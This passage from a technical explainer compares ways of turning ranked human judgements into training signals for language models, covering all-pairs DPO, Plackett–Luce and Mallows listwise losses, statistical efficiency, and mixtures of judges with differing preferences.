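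### Why InstructGPT kept the pairs together

Keeping all pairs can also cause overfitting, as OpenAI found when it trained the reward model for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled all these pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

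The cause was repeated training on the same responses. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so shuffling the pairs spreads it over as many as eight separate updates. The reward model already tended to overfit when it was trained on the data more than once.

They solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The model scores each of the nine responses once, the program calculates the loss for all 36 pairs from those nine scores, and all the pairs contribute to the same update. This took much less computation than processing each pair separately. The reward model also stopped overfitting, and it predicted held-out comparisons much better.

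They also divided the loss by the number of pairs. Lambert explains that without this, prompts with more responses would have more weight just because they produce more pairs. A ranking of nine responses would have six times as many loss terms as a ranking of four, although each ranking is one person's judgement of the responses to one prompt.

DPO has a similar problem with repetition. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open methods for training chat models, describes an experiment with UltraFeedback, a data set of about 64,000 prompts with four graded responses each. The developers increased the number of pairs from 64,000 to 180,000 and then 383,000 without adding prompts. Four responses form six pairs, and the largest set has almost six pairs per prompt, so it must contain nearly every possible pair. The extra pairs brought no significant overall gain and slightly lowered the scores on three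 benchmarks, whereas adding new prompts did help.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found the same in a very small experiment with a model that writes sonnets. DPO with 65 pairs from 65 prompts did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning, but 325 pairs from 65 prompts brought no improvement at any point in training. With so little data, the difference could be chance.

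### One pair or all pairs in language models

Experiments that directly compare ways of choosing pairs give mixed results. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. The baseline paired the best response with one of the others at random. Pairing it with all three others raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 90.6% to 91.6%, and evaluators preferred the resulting model to the baseline in 58% of comparisons. With all six pairs, the figures were 90.3% and 48%. The paper calls using all six pairs harmful, but the head-to-head comparisons used MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts, so 48% is no evidence of harm and even 58% could be due to chance.

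Zhao and colleagues found larger differences with eight responses per prompt, ranked by a reward model. They averaged the loss over the pairs and measured how often each trained model beat the starting model. As judges, they used a model trained to compare pairs of responses, on 1,968 test prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo, on AlpacaEval.

| Model and recipe | Win rate, preference model (%) | Win rate, AlpacaEval (%) |
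|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, best against worst | 60.8 | 58.0 |
| 0.5 billion, best against each other response | 60.3 | 58.7 |
| 0.5 billion, all pairs | 63.8 | 57.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, best against worst | 71.9 | 74.8 |
| 7 billion, best against each other response | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| 7 billion, all pairs | 85.3 | 82.8 |

For the larger model, both recipes that use all eight responses clearly beat the single pair, but neither beats the other on both measures. For the smaller model, the differences are minor. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a variety of losers matters more than a variety of winners.

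The table probably overstates the advantage of using all pairs, because it reports each recipe at its best value of β. For the larger model, that was 0.01 for the single best-against-worst pair and 0.05 for the other recipes. The single pair improved each time β was lowered, and 0.01 was the lowest value tried, so a still lower one might have helped. With β at 0.01 for every recipe, all pairs led the single pair by only 0.8 points according to the preference model, but by almost 8 points on AlpacaEval.

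On AlpacaEval, the model trained on all pairs also wrote answers about 20% longer than the one trained on a single pair, and judges often favour longer answers. Training took 12.6 hours with all pairs and 3.5 hours with one. Almost all the extra time came from processing eight responses instead of two, since pairing the best response with each of the other seven took as long as using all 28 pairs. A trainer could have spent those nine hours on new prompts, which is what helped in the *Tulu 3* experiment.

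The newest comparison is by Leng and colleagues, who used 16 responses per prompt for their two smaller models and 8 for the largest. Their version of all pairs keeps only those that match a response from the top half of the ranking with one from the bottom half, which is 64 of the 120 pairs in a group of 16. In the running example, this would keep AC, AD, BC and BD and give A, B, C and D initial weights of +2, +2, −2 and −2, with no preference between A and B. The table shows average scores over benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

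| Model | Before DPO | Random top–bottom pair | Best against worst | All top–bottom pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 27.9 | 32.8 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 39.0 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | 47.3 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 59.6 |

A random pair had the highest average on the smallest model that Leng and colleagues tested, which contradicts their claim that using the whole group consistently beats using a single pair. On the larger models, training on all top–bottom pairs scored 3.1 to 3.5 points more than training on a random pair, but only 1.2 to 1.5 more than training on the best and worst responses. So more than half of the gain came from choosing a better pair. They report best against worst at only one value of β, but on the two smaller models they tried four values for the other recipes.

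In another experiment with group sizes from 2 to 16, most of the improvement had appeared by size 8. Other losses that used the whole group scored about the same as training on all top–bottom pairs, so the exact weighting seems to matter less than whether the policy is trained on the other responses at all.

### How bad the worst response should be

Keeping only the best and worst responses also causes a problem as groups grow, because the worst response becomes more extreme. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 and trained four models on the highest- and lowest-scored responses. More samples brought no lasting improvement, and some models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell.

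They then tried every pairing of seven points in the range of scores, from the minimum to the maximum. The best loser was usually about two standard deviations below the prompt's mean score. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing it with a winner two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about three points better than the usual method. When the same winner was paired with another good response, one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6%.

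The logistic factor may explain this. If the loser is obviously bad, the policy soon separates it from the winner, s falls towards zero, and the pair has little further effect on training. Xiao and colleagues did find that best–worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which they take as a possible sign of overfitting. But if the two responses are nearly equal, the policy has difficulty separating them, and the reward model may have ranked them in the wrong order.

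*AIR* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a language model as the judge. Pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 points worked better than pairs whose scores differed by 1 point or by 4 or more. It also helped if the winner scored at least 8.

Xiao and colleagues suggest using the best of all the samples as the winner and the worst of five random samples as the loser. Performance then improved as the number of samples grew, up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but for normally distributed scores it lies only about 1.2 standard deviations below on average, while the worst of 200 lies about 2.7 below. In groups of four or five, the worst response is therefore rarely too extreme, and the rule changes little or nothing.

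## What is lost even when every pair is kept

Splitting a ranking of four items, A to D, into all six pairs preserves the order. A wins three comparisons, B two, C one and D none, so anyone with all six pairs can reconstruct the ranking. Keeping every pair also avoids the bias that a poor choice of pairs introduces.

A pairwise loss treats the six pairs as separate judgements, which discards the information that they came from the same ranking. For a fixed set of responses, its total depends only on how often each response beat each of the others, whichever rankings the wins came from. This matters little if all judges share the same utilities, but it can completely hide their disagreement if they don't.

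### Six pairs are worth 3.6

The pairs from one ranking contain overlapping information. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C. Other pairs overlap only partly. Suppose four responses have equal utilities, so that every order is equally likely. A beats B half the time overall, but in rankings where A beats C, A also beats B two-thirds of the time, because A tends to be near the top of those rankings.

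The six pairs from a ranking of four responses carry less information than six independent pairs because they overlap. When utilities are equal, a pairwise loss adjusts a response's estimated utility according to how far its win count is from the average, so random variation in the win count becomes error in the estimate. If three separate judges compared A with B, C and D, A's win count would be like the number of heads in three coin tosses, with a variance of 3/4. In a ranking, A is equally likely to win 0, 1, 2 or 3 comparisons, which gives a variance of 5/4. A real advantage in utility would raise A's average win count by the same amount in both cases. Statisticians measure information by the reciprocal of an estimate's variance, so the six pairs from one ranking carry 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 times the information of six independent pairs, equivalent to 3.6 independent pairs.

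For K responses, the variance of the win count is (K − 1)/4 with independent pairs and (K² − 1)/12 in a ranking. The ratio is

[(K − 1)/4] / [(K² − 1)/12] = 3/(K + 1).

A ranking of nine items contains 36 pairs, but they carry only as much information as 0.3 × 36 = 10.8 independent pairs. Treating all 36 as independent therefore makes the standard errors for the utilities too small by a factor of 1.8. The number of pairs grows with the square of K, the number of items ranked, while the information they carry grows roughly in proportion to K.

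*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that, under the Plackett–Luce model, pairs with no response in common, such as AB and CD, are independent. But a ranking of four responses yields at most two such pairs at once, and a ranking of nine at most four, so keeping only these would discard much of the ranking.

By this measure, a ranking of nine responses is worth three times as much as a ranking of four, but InstructGPT's developers gave both the same total weight. However, the calculation assumes that the same responses appear in many rankings, and the developers also had to balance prompts against each other.

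The figures change when utilities differ. In the running example, D loses about 98% of its comparisons, and results this predictable add little information. The information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins. The three pairs with D therefore together carry about a fifth as much information as one evenly matched pair. Most of the information comes from AB, AC and BC. Three nearly even pairs from one ranking carry about as much information as 2.25 independent pairs.

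### How much of the ranking a pairwise loss uses

No method can get six independent pairs' worth of information out of one ranking of four, so the figure of 3.6 doesn't mean that splitting the ranking wasted 2.4 pairs. The fair comparison is with the Plackett–Luce likelihood of the whole ranking, which gives the most precise estimates possible in large samples if the model is right.

When m equally good responses remain, each has a 1/m chance of being the next pick, so the pick carries information of (1/m)(1 − 1/m) about each one's utility. A given response is still among the last m with probability m/K. Multiplying these and adding up the picks from m = K down to m = 2 gives

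(1/K) × Σ(1 − 1/m) = (K − H_K)/K,

where H_K is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. On the same scale, K − 1 independent comparisons would provide (K − 1)/4, and the overlap reduces this by the factor 3/(K + 1). Dividing the pairwise figure by the full one gives the efficiency of full breaking:

efficiency = 3K(K − 1) / [4(K + 1)(K − H_K)].

The table also expresses the information in the whole ranking as a number of independent pairs, which works out at 2(K − H_K).

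| Group size | Pairs | Worth with a pairwise loss | Worth with the full likelihood | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 120 | 21.2 | 25.2 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 93.0 | 118.5 | 0.79 |

The efficiency falls towards 0.75 as groups become very large. With groups of four, a trainer who uses full breaking needs about 6% more rankings to reach the same precision, and with groups of nine about 14% more.

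*A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) treats the general case, in which utilities differ and groups vary in size. It proves that full breaking still converges to the true utilities, provided that the utilities stay within bounds and the comparisons connect the items well enough. Because the estimate averages over many independent rankings, the overlap between pairs doesn't prevent convergence and affects only the variance. The paper gives a formula for this variance that needs only the probabilities of orders among two or three items. With equal utilities, the formula reduces to the result above.

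At the best fit of a pairwise loss, each response's average rank in the data equals the average rank that the model predicts. The estimate therefore uses only average ranks, while the full likelihood also depends on which responses remained at each pick.

In simulations with 200 items, groups of five and utilities between −0.5 and 0.5, Han and Xu found a standard deviation of 0.153 for full breaking and 0.146 for the full likelihood. Squaring the ratio gives an efficiency of 0.91, close to the 0.92 from the equal-utility formula. Full breaking had the smaller worst-case error in about one simulation in five. Using only the winner of each group gave a standard deviation of 0.279, about what the full likelihood would give with almost three quarters of the rankings discarded.

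When the simulations mixed groups of three to six items, the efficiency was about 0.90, slightly below what the formula gives for any of these sizes alone. The equal-utility calculation also gives 0.90 for this mixture. Mixing sizes lowers the efficiency because each pair from a larger group counts as much as a pair from a smaller group but carries less information.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) compares the two losses for reward models that are linear in known features. With enough data, the full likelihood again has lower variance. But none of these results covers a large neural network trained on one ranking per prompt, where overfitting may matter more than a few per cent of efficiency.

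### Why partial rankings need unequal weights

Judges often give only part of a ranking, and weighting all the resulting pairs equally can then cause bias. Take F, G and H again, with strengths 2, 1 and 1, and suppose the judge names only the worst of the three. This gives two pairs, one for the worst response's loss to each of the others. In 12 judgements, G is named worst five times on average and F twice, so the pairs imply odds of 2.5 for F against G instead of the true 2. Naming only the best gives the correct odds, as in the earlier count.

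Under the Plackett–Luce model, the odds of picking F over G don't depend on the other responses, but a response's odds of being ranked last do. This can be a problem with grades, which in the running example show only that D was worst.

Khetan and Oh show which pairs are safe to use. They look for separators, items that rank above at least one other item and whose order relative to every other item is known from the judge's answer. A pair is safe if its winner is a separator. In their example with six items, a is first, e is fifth and f is last, while the order of b, c and d is only partly known. The answer implies 13 pairs, but only six are safe, namely a's five wins and e's win over f.

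As with complete rankings, all of a separator's pairs must have the same weight, but the weight can differ between separators. Khetan and Oh recommend a weight of 1/(K − p) for each pair of a separator at rank p. In the example, each of a's five pairs gets a weight of 1/5, and e's single pair gets a weight of 1. Every separator then has the same total weight, however many items it beats. With these weights, their bound on the error depends on the total number of separators in the data, not the number of pairs.

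In one simulation, 1,024 judges ranked their top eight out of 128 items, and another 81,920 judges each picked the better of two. Each long ranking yields 988 pairs, so the rankings outweighed the single comparisons when all pairs had equal weight. The squared error was then about ten times as large as with the recommended weights. In another simulation, judges revealed eight random positions in a ranking of 128 items. The recommended estimator kept improving as data accumulated, while one that used random pairs with equal weights did not converge to the truth. With little data, however, the biased, equally weighted estimator can have the smaller error because its variance is lower.

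The weights also help with complete rankings. In the equal-utility calculation, they raise the efficiency from 0.94 to 0.97 for groups of four and from 0.88 to 0.97 for groups of nine. This fits with Khetan and Oh's simulations, in which weighted pairs performed as well as the full likelihood when judges ranked their top choices. Their proofs assume that the form of the answer is fixed in advance, such as "name your top two". With grades, the ties depend on the responses, so the proofs don't apply.

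### When judges want different things

If all judges share one set of utilities and the trainer keeps every pair, the loss is modest, and better weights recover most of it. But judges may not share one set of utilities. Khetan and Oh took the 5,000 sushi rankings that Azari Soufiani and colleagues had used, combined them into a single order by each of three methods, and measured how well each order matched people's own rankings. The average Kendall's tau was 0.309 for the full likelihood, 0.309 for weighted pairs and 0.315 for a simple count based on ranks. The method hardly mattered, and even the best order agreed with a typical person on only about two thirds of the pairs. The disagreement could be random variation around a shared taste, or people could have lastingly different tastes.

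Pairs can fail to show which explanation of the judges' rankings is right. If half the judges always rank three responses A ≻ B ≻ C and the other half always rank them C ≻ B ≻ A, the judges split evenly on every pair, as they would on average if they all ranked at random.

| Result | Two camps | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 50% | 50% |
| B beats C | 50% | 50% |
| A beats C | 50% | 50% |
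| A is first | 50% | 33% |
| B is first | 0% | 33% |
| C is first | 50% | 33% |

A pairwise loss has the same value for both groups of judges, whatever utilities the model assigns, so training on either group teaches the model that the three responses are equally good. That is reasonable if the judges choose at random. If they are split into two camps, a developer might prefer to offer two versions of the policy, or to choose B as a compromise that nobody ranks last.

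Switching to the Plackett–Luce likelihood does not solve this if each response still has a single utility. Fitted to the two camps, the model gives B a strength of √2 and the other responses a strength of 1, so it predicts that B comes first 41% of the time, although B never does. The data contain evidence of the two camps, but this model cannot represent them.

### Which judgements can separate the camps

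A mixture model has several types of judge, each with its own utilities and share of the population. It is identifiable if two different sets of shares and utilities never produce the same distribution of data, unless they differ only in how the types are named. If the model isn't identifiable, even unlimited data can't guarantee recovering the right shares and utilities.

Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that neither pairs nor rankings of three items are enough to identify a mixture of two Plackett–Luce types. Rankings of four items are enough, as are the top three places in a longer ranking, or the top two places together with pairs. For three types, rankings of five or fewer items are not enough, and they left open what would be sufficient in every case. Four is therefore the smallest group size at which complete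 rankings always identify two types, but a trainer who uses only the frequencies of the pairs loses this guarantee.

Their algorithm counts how often certain partial orders occur, such as "A first, B second" or "A beats C". It then looks for the shares and utilities whose predicted frequencies are closest to the counts. They prove that two versions are consistent for two types, one based on top-two places and pairs and the other on choices from sets of two, three and four. They tested both on simulated rankings of ten items and averaged the results across 2,000 trials. The errors shrank towards zero as the data grew, and with complete rankings both methods were more accurate than an earlier one that used only the top three places.

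Pairs do usually contain enough information to separate two types, and the evenly split camps are an exception. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that mixtures of two Bradley–Terry types are generically identifiable, meaning that any exceptions are so rare that parameters drawn at random would almost never hit one. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes this from strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions.

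Near-exceptions are almost as bad in practice. If the camps split 55–45, so do all three pairs. A single Bradley–Terry utility per response can't produce this pattern, because odds of 1.22 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 1.49 for A over C, a 60% probability. This gap of five percentage points is the only sign of a second type, and after 400 comparisons of A with C the standard error would still be 2.5 points. With one ranking per prompt, a trainer could detect the gap only by combining evidence across prompts.

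### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, do combine prompts. They assume that each response has known features, such as relevance or style, and that a judge's reward is a weighted sum of them. They aim to recover the distribution of these weights across judges from one answer per judge.

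They show that pairs can't do this in general. If half the judges have one set of weights and the other half have the opposite weights, every pair splits evenly, whatever the weights are. Having judges choose the best of three responses removes the ambiguity. Suppose the three responses have values of 1, 0 and −1 on a single feature, and the weights are +1 and −1. Judges with a weight of +1 choose the responses 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and the other judges reverse these figures. Overall, the middle response wins 24% of the time, compared with 33% if the judges were indifferent.

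The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 econometrics paper, requires at least three options and an unlimited number of judges. The features must vary over a continuous range that includes zero and be independent of who is judging, and very large weights must be sufficiently rare. These assumptions explain why the theorem needs only three options, while Zhao and Xia need rankings of four. Zhao and Xia allow each type to have any utilities for a fixed set of items, whereas in the theorem the same few weights must explain choices among responses whose features vary continuously.

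Chidambaram and colleagues developed EM-DPO to train on such data. It starts with one copy of the policy for each assumed type of judge and alternates between two steps. First, it estimates how likely each judge is to belong to each type, based on how well each copy predicts that judge's choices. Then it trains every copy with a DPO loss on all the choices, giving most weight to judges who probably belong to that copy's type. When judges choose among three options, the loss uses the probability of picking the winner from all three.

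This was tested with simulated judges, who chose phrases that matched their personality. Two types, each making up 30% of the judges, had exactly opposite tastes, and the remaining 40% were a third type. Each judge made one choice. The table shows how often the trained model favoured the preferred phrase. Where there were several models, each type was matched with the one that suited it best.

| Method | Type 1 (%) | Opposite of type 1 (%) | Type 3 (%) |
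|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one model | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Choices among three improved the results for both opposed types, as the theory predicts, but those results remained far below the ones with known types. The third type did slightly worse. Some of the improvement may come from more information per answer, because picking the best of three evenly matched responses gives as much information as 1.33 independent pairs, even when all judges agree. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from identifiability.

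### Several answers from the same judge

Pairs can also reveal types if the trainer knows which ones came from the same judge. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that enough varied comparisons determine one judge's weights exactly, although the number required grows with the number of features. In a second experiment, they used opinion polls to simulate 1,500 judges from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each making 32 pairwise choices. Even with this many choices per judge, separating the types brought little overall gain in accuracy. EM-DPO was 2.9 points more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and 1.3 for Pakistan, but 1.7 points less accurate for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico.

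Chidambaram and colleagues made a single shared policy fairer to different types of judge. They define a type's regret as the reward it loses by using the shared policy instead of its own best one. They repeatedly retrain the shared policy, giving more weight to judges from the types with the largest regret. This cut the worst regret from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73 on the opinion data, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data. The method assumes a small number of distinct types, although real preferences probably vary continuously, and its results can depend on the initial grouping of judges.

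A simpler test for lasting disagreement is to ask the same person the same question twice. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) compare how often two different judges disagree with how often one judge gives two different answers, and use the gap between the rates to measure lasting disagreement. With the two camps above, different judges disagree about A and B half the time, but no judge changes sides. If everyone ranks at random, both rates are 50%. A forced choice can also hide judges who have no preference, so Saravanan and colleagues recommend letting some judges abstain. They validated the method only on synthetic data.

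Many data sets do not allow any of this. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that large collections are often anonymous or have too few comparisons per person, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that repeated comparisons from one user are hard to obtain. A ranking helps because it already contains several comparisons by one judge. If the trainer stores a ranking identifier with every pair, someone can later reassemble the rankings and look for different types of judge, even if the first training run uses only a pairwise loss.

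## Training on the whole ranking with a listwise loss

With groups of four responses, a pairwise loss on all six pairs needs about 6% more rankings than the full Plackett–Luce likelihood to reach the same precision. A listwise loss avoids this inefficiency by treating the ranking as one observation. Papers on listwise losses often report much larger improvements over DPO, but many of them train DPO on only the best and worst response from each group.

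### The Plackett–Luce version of DPO

For A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, the Plackett–Luce model needs three picks: A from four responses, B from three and C from two, each with a probability in proportion to exp(r), where r is the reward. DPO's expression for the reward can be used here too:

r(x, y) = g(y) + β log Z(x), where g(y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The quantity g is the implicit reward. As with a single pair, the loss is practical only if the costly sum Z(x) drops out. Taking exponentials gives exp(r) = Z^β · exp(g), and the probability of the first pick becomes

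P(A first) = Z^β exp(g(A)) / [Z^β exp(g(A)) + Z^β exp(g(B)) + Z^β exp(g(C)) + Z^β exp(g(D))].

All the responses answer the same prompt, so every term contains the same factor Z^β, and it cancels. The later picks have fewer terms in the denominator, but each term still contains Z^β. The factor therefore cancels at every stage, as Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, point out. The loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the picks:

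loss = −log{exp(g(A)) / [exp(g(A)) + exp(g(B)) + exp(g(C)) + exp(g(D))]}
− log{exp(g(B)) / [exp(g(B)) + exp(g(C)) + exp(g(D))]}
− log{exp(g(C)) / [exp(g(C)) + exp(g(D))]}.

With two responses there is only one pick, and the loss is the same as ordinary DPO's.

*Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) arrives at the same link from a different starting point. It treats training as an inference problem, in which the trainer observes the order of a batch of responses and looks for a policy that makes this order likely while staying close to the current policy. If the order follows the Plackett–Luce model and the batch contains two responses, the result is DPO. If the trainer observes only which response won, a further approximation gives the score minus the group mean, as used in GRPO. The derivation shows that these methods are related, but it gives no reason to expect larger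 groups to train a better model.

### Why the bottom ranks get the hardest push

In each pick, the chosen response gets a weight of 1 − p and each response left behind gets −p, where p is that response's own chance of being picked according to the policy. At the start all implicit rewards are zero, so every remaining response has the same chance. Leaving out the common factor β, the weights are:

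| Pick | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A from four | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B from three | 0 | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| C from two | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Total | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

In general, the response at rank i starts with a weight of

1 − [1/K + 1/(K − 1) + … + 1/(K − i + 1)].

All-pairs DPO starts with equal steps between neighbours. The listwise loss starts with steps of 0.33 from A to B, 0.50 from B to C and 1.00 from C to D, so it separates the bottom two most strongly. This is because the last pick has only one loser, which takes the whole downward push, while the first pick spreads its push over three. The imbalance grows with group size. With eight responses, the top two differ by only 0.14 and the bottom two still by 1.00, with the best response getting +0.88 and the worst −1.72.

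The Plackett–Luce model is equivalent to assuming that a judge perceives each response's utility with a random error that has a long upper tail. Such errors sometimes make a poor response look excellent but almost never make a good one look terrible. If the model is right, last place is therefore stronger evidence about a response's quality than first place.

Real judges may be most careful at the top of the ranking. Someone who ranks eight answers has reason to choose the best one carefully, but little reason to think hard about which is seventh and which is eighth. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) suggests that the top few responses are relatively easy to select, and that the order of the rest is harder to judge and adds noise. The loss's emphasis on the bottom of the ranking does no harm in the running example, because D is obviously the worst. But if D had scored 2.8, close to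 C's 2.9, the order of C and D would be almost random, and the loss would still push hardest on it.

The emphasis fades as the policy learns. If training has raised A's implicit reward to 1 and lowered D's to −1, with B and C still at 0, the weights are +0.47, +0.38, −0.35 and −0.50. The largest gap between neighbouring weights is then between B and C, which the policy has not yet separated.

### Losses that use fewer picks or a different choice model

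A trainer who distrusts the lower ranks can drop the later picks. Tang and Feng derive losses for judges who name only the best response or the top few in order. With only the first pick, the initial weights are +0.75 for A and −0.25 for each of the others, the same proportions as when A is paired with each of the others. With two picks, the weights are +0.75 for A, +0.42 for B, and −0.58 each for C and D, and the unreliable comparison of C with D has no effect.

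De Vries and colleagues go further and leave out the negative weights. Their method draws small random samples from a store of past responses, keeps the best few from each sample, and trains the policy to make those more likely. On a question-answering task with a search tool, a model with 3 billion parameters trained this way reached 35.5% accuracy, compared with published figures of 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, keeping the best one or two of five attempts worked about as well as GRPO and PPO. When they kept three, the success rate peaked at around 40% and then collapsed. A ranking shows which attempts are best but not whether they succeeded, so when a sample contained fewer than three solved puzzles, the method also kept failures and trained the policy to imitate them.

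Tang and Feng also replace the Plackett–Luce model with a Mallows model, which assumes one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. In the version they use, Mallows-RMJ, a response's chance of being picked as the best is multiplied by φ for each response in the group that the central ranking places above it. The better of two responses therefore wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), however large the gap between them. With φ at 0.25, A has an 80% chance of beating B and the same chance of beating D, whereas the Plackett–Luce model gives 52% and 98%.

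The exact Mallows loss counts misordered responses, so it changes in steps and has no useful gradient. Tang and Feng smooth the steps with the logistic function, which scales each comparison's gradient by σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), where z is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. This factor is largest when the rewards are equal and shrinks when the policy strongly agrees or disagrees with the judge. If the policy favours the loser by 4, the factor is 0.02, compared with 0.98 for DPO. A wrong label then does little damage, but the policy also learns little from its worst mistakes. Tang and Feng also give more weight to prompts on which the model's next-token probabilities are concentrated, using this concentration as a proxy for agreement among judges.

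According to Tang and Feng, their loss puts more weight on the higher ranks. In a ranking of four, the comparison of A with B counts three times, B with C twice and C with D once. However, most of this weighting cancels in the first update. A gets +3. B gets −3 from its loss to A and +2 from its win over C, which leaves −1. C gets −2 + 1 = −1, and D gets −1. These weights are the same as if the judge had named only the best response. The order of B, C and D starts to matter only after the first update has changed the policy.

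### Losses that also use scores

LiPO, a 2024 framework by Tianqi Liu and colleagues, takes its losses from research on web search. Search engineers often measure a ranking by its normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Zhao and colleagues define it by giving each response a quality label ψ between 0 and 1 and a gain of 2^ψ − 1. They divide the gain by log₂(place + 1), so a good response counts for less when it appears further down. NDCG is the sum of these discounted gains over the list, divided by the largest sum that any order could give.

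If we rescale the running example's scores to between 0 and 1, the gains are 1.00, 0.97, 0.93 and 0. A policy that ranks B above A has an NDCG of 0.994, and one that puts D first and keeps the others in order has 0.73.

The variant LiPO-λ keeps all pairs but multiplies each pair's DPO loss by how much swapping the two responses would change the sum. This scheme is called LambdaRank. When the policy has the right order, the pair AD counts 46 times as much as AB. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are equal, so the policy has no order and the weights depend on how the program breaks ties.

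Zhao and colleagues train on a smooth approximation of NDCG, a method they call Ordinal Preference Optimization, also known as Permutative Preference Alignment. NDCG changes only when two responses swap places, so its gradient is zero between swaps. The method replaces the sort with a matrix giving the probability that each response belongs in each place, and these probabilities change smoothly with the implicit rewards. At the start of training, each response's weight is proportional to its gain minus the group's mean gain, so training begins almost like GRPO, with gains in place of scores. Zhao and colleagues also found that closer approximations to the true NDCG produced worse models, possibly because the true measure has long flat stretches.

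*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes another LiPO loss, which turns the labels into target probabilities that add up to one. Each response's weight is its target probability minus its current share of the group's total exp(g). If one response has all the target probability, this is the loss for the best response alone, which with two responses is DPO.

### Comparing sets and distributions

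*Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) requires only a set of chosen responses and a set of rejected ones. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the chosen set's share of the total exp(g). If A and B are chosen and C and D are rejected, the initial weights are +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Later in training, the chosen response with the highest implicit reward gets the largest positive weight, so the loss can become small even if only one chosen response has a high implicit reward.

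A weighted version splits the group at its mean score, which puts C on the chosen side in the running example. It also increases each response's implicit reward inside the loss by a multiple of the distance between the response's score and the mean. With a multiplier of 1, D's initial weight grows in magnitude from −0.25 to −0.71, because its score is the furthest from the mean.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) builds two distributions from each ranking, an aligned one that favours the higher ranks and an unaligned one that favours the lower ranks. For four responses, from highest to lowest rank, the aligned shares are 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0, and the unaligned shares are 0, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.64. The method, f-RPO, trains the policy to distinguish between the two distributions. Its initial weights are proportional to the aligned share minus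 the unaligned share, which gives +0.50, +0.25, −0.11 and −0.64.

Unlike DPO, f-RPO uses each response's own implicit reward, not just the differences between rewards. The version based on the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies the aligned share by exp(−g). If B becomes less likely during training and its implicit reward falls to −1, its weight rises from +0.25 to +0.82. This works against a known problem with DPO, whose loss can fall while every response becomes less likely. In the version based on total variation, the push on a response fades once its probability has moved far from the reference policy's in either direction.

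The table compares the first update under these losses, with each row scaled so that the positive weights add up to 1. The LambdaRank row assumes that ties are broken in the right order.

| Loss | Information used | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Order | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Plackett–Luce, whole ranking | Order | +0.64 | +0.36 | −0.07 | −0.93 |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | Order | +0.64 | +0.36 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
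| Plackett–Luce, best only | Best response | +1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Mallows-RMJ, whole ranking | Order | +1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| f-RPO | Order | +0.67 | +0.33 | −0.15 | −0.85 |
| Sets, A and B against C and D | Two sets | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| LambdaRank | Scores | +0.74 | +0.22 | +0.03 | −1.00 |
| NDCG | Scores | +0.38 | +0.33 | +0.29 | −1.00 |

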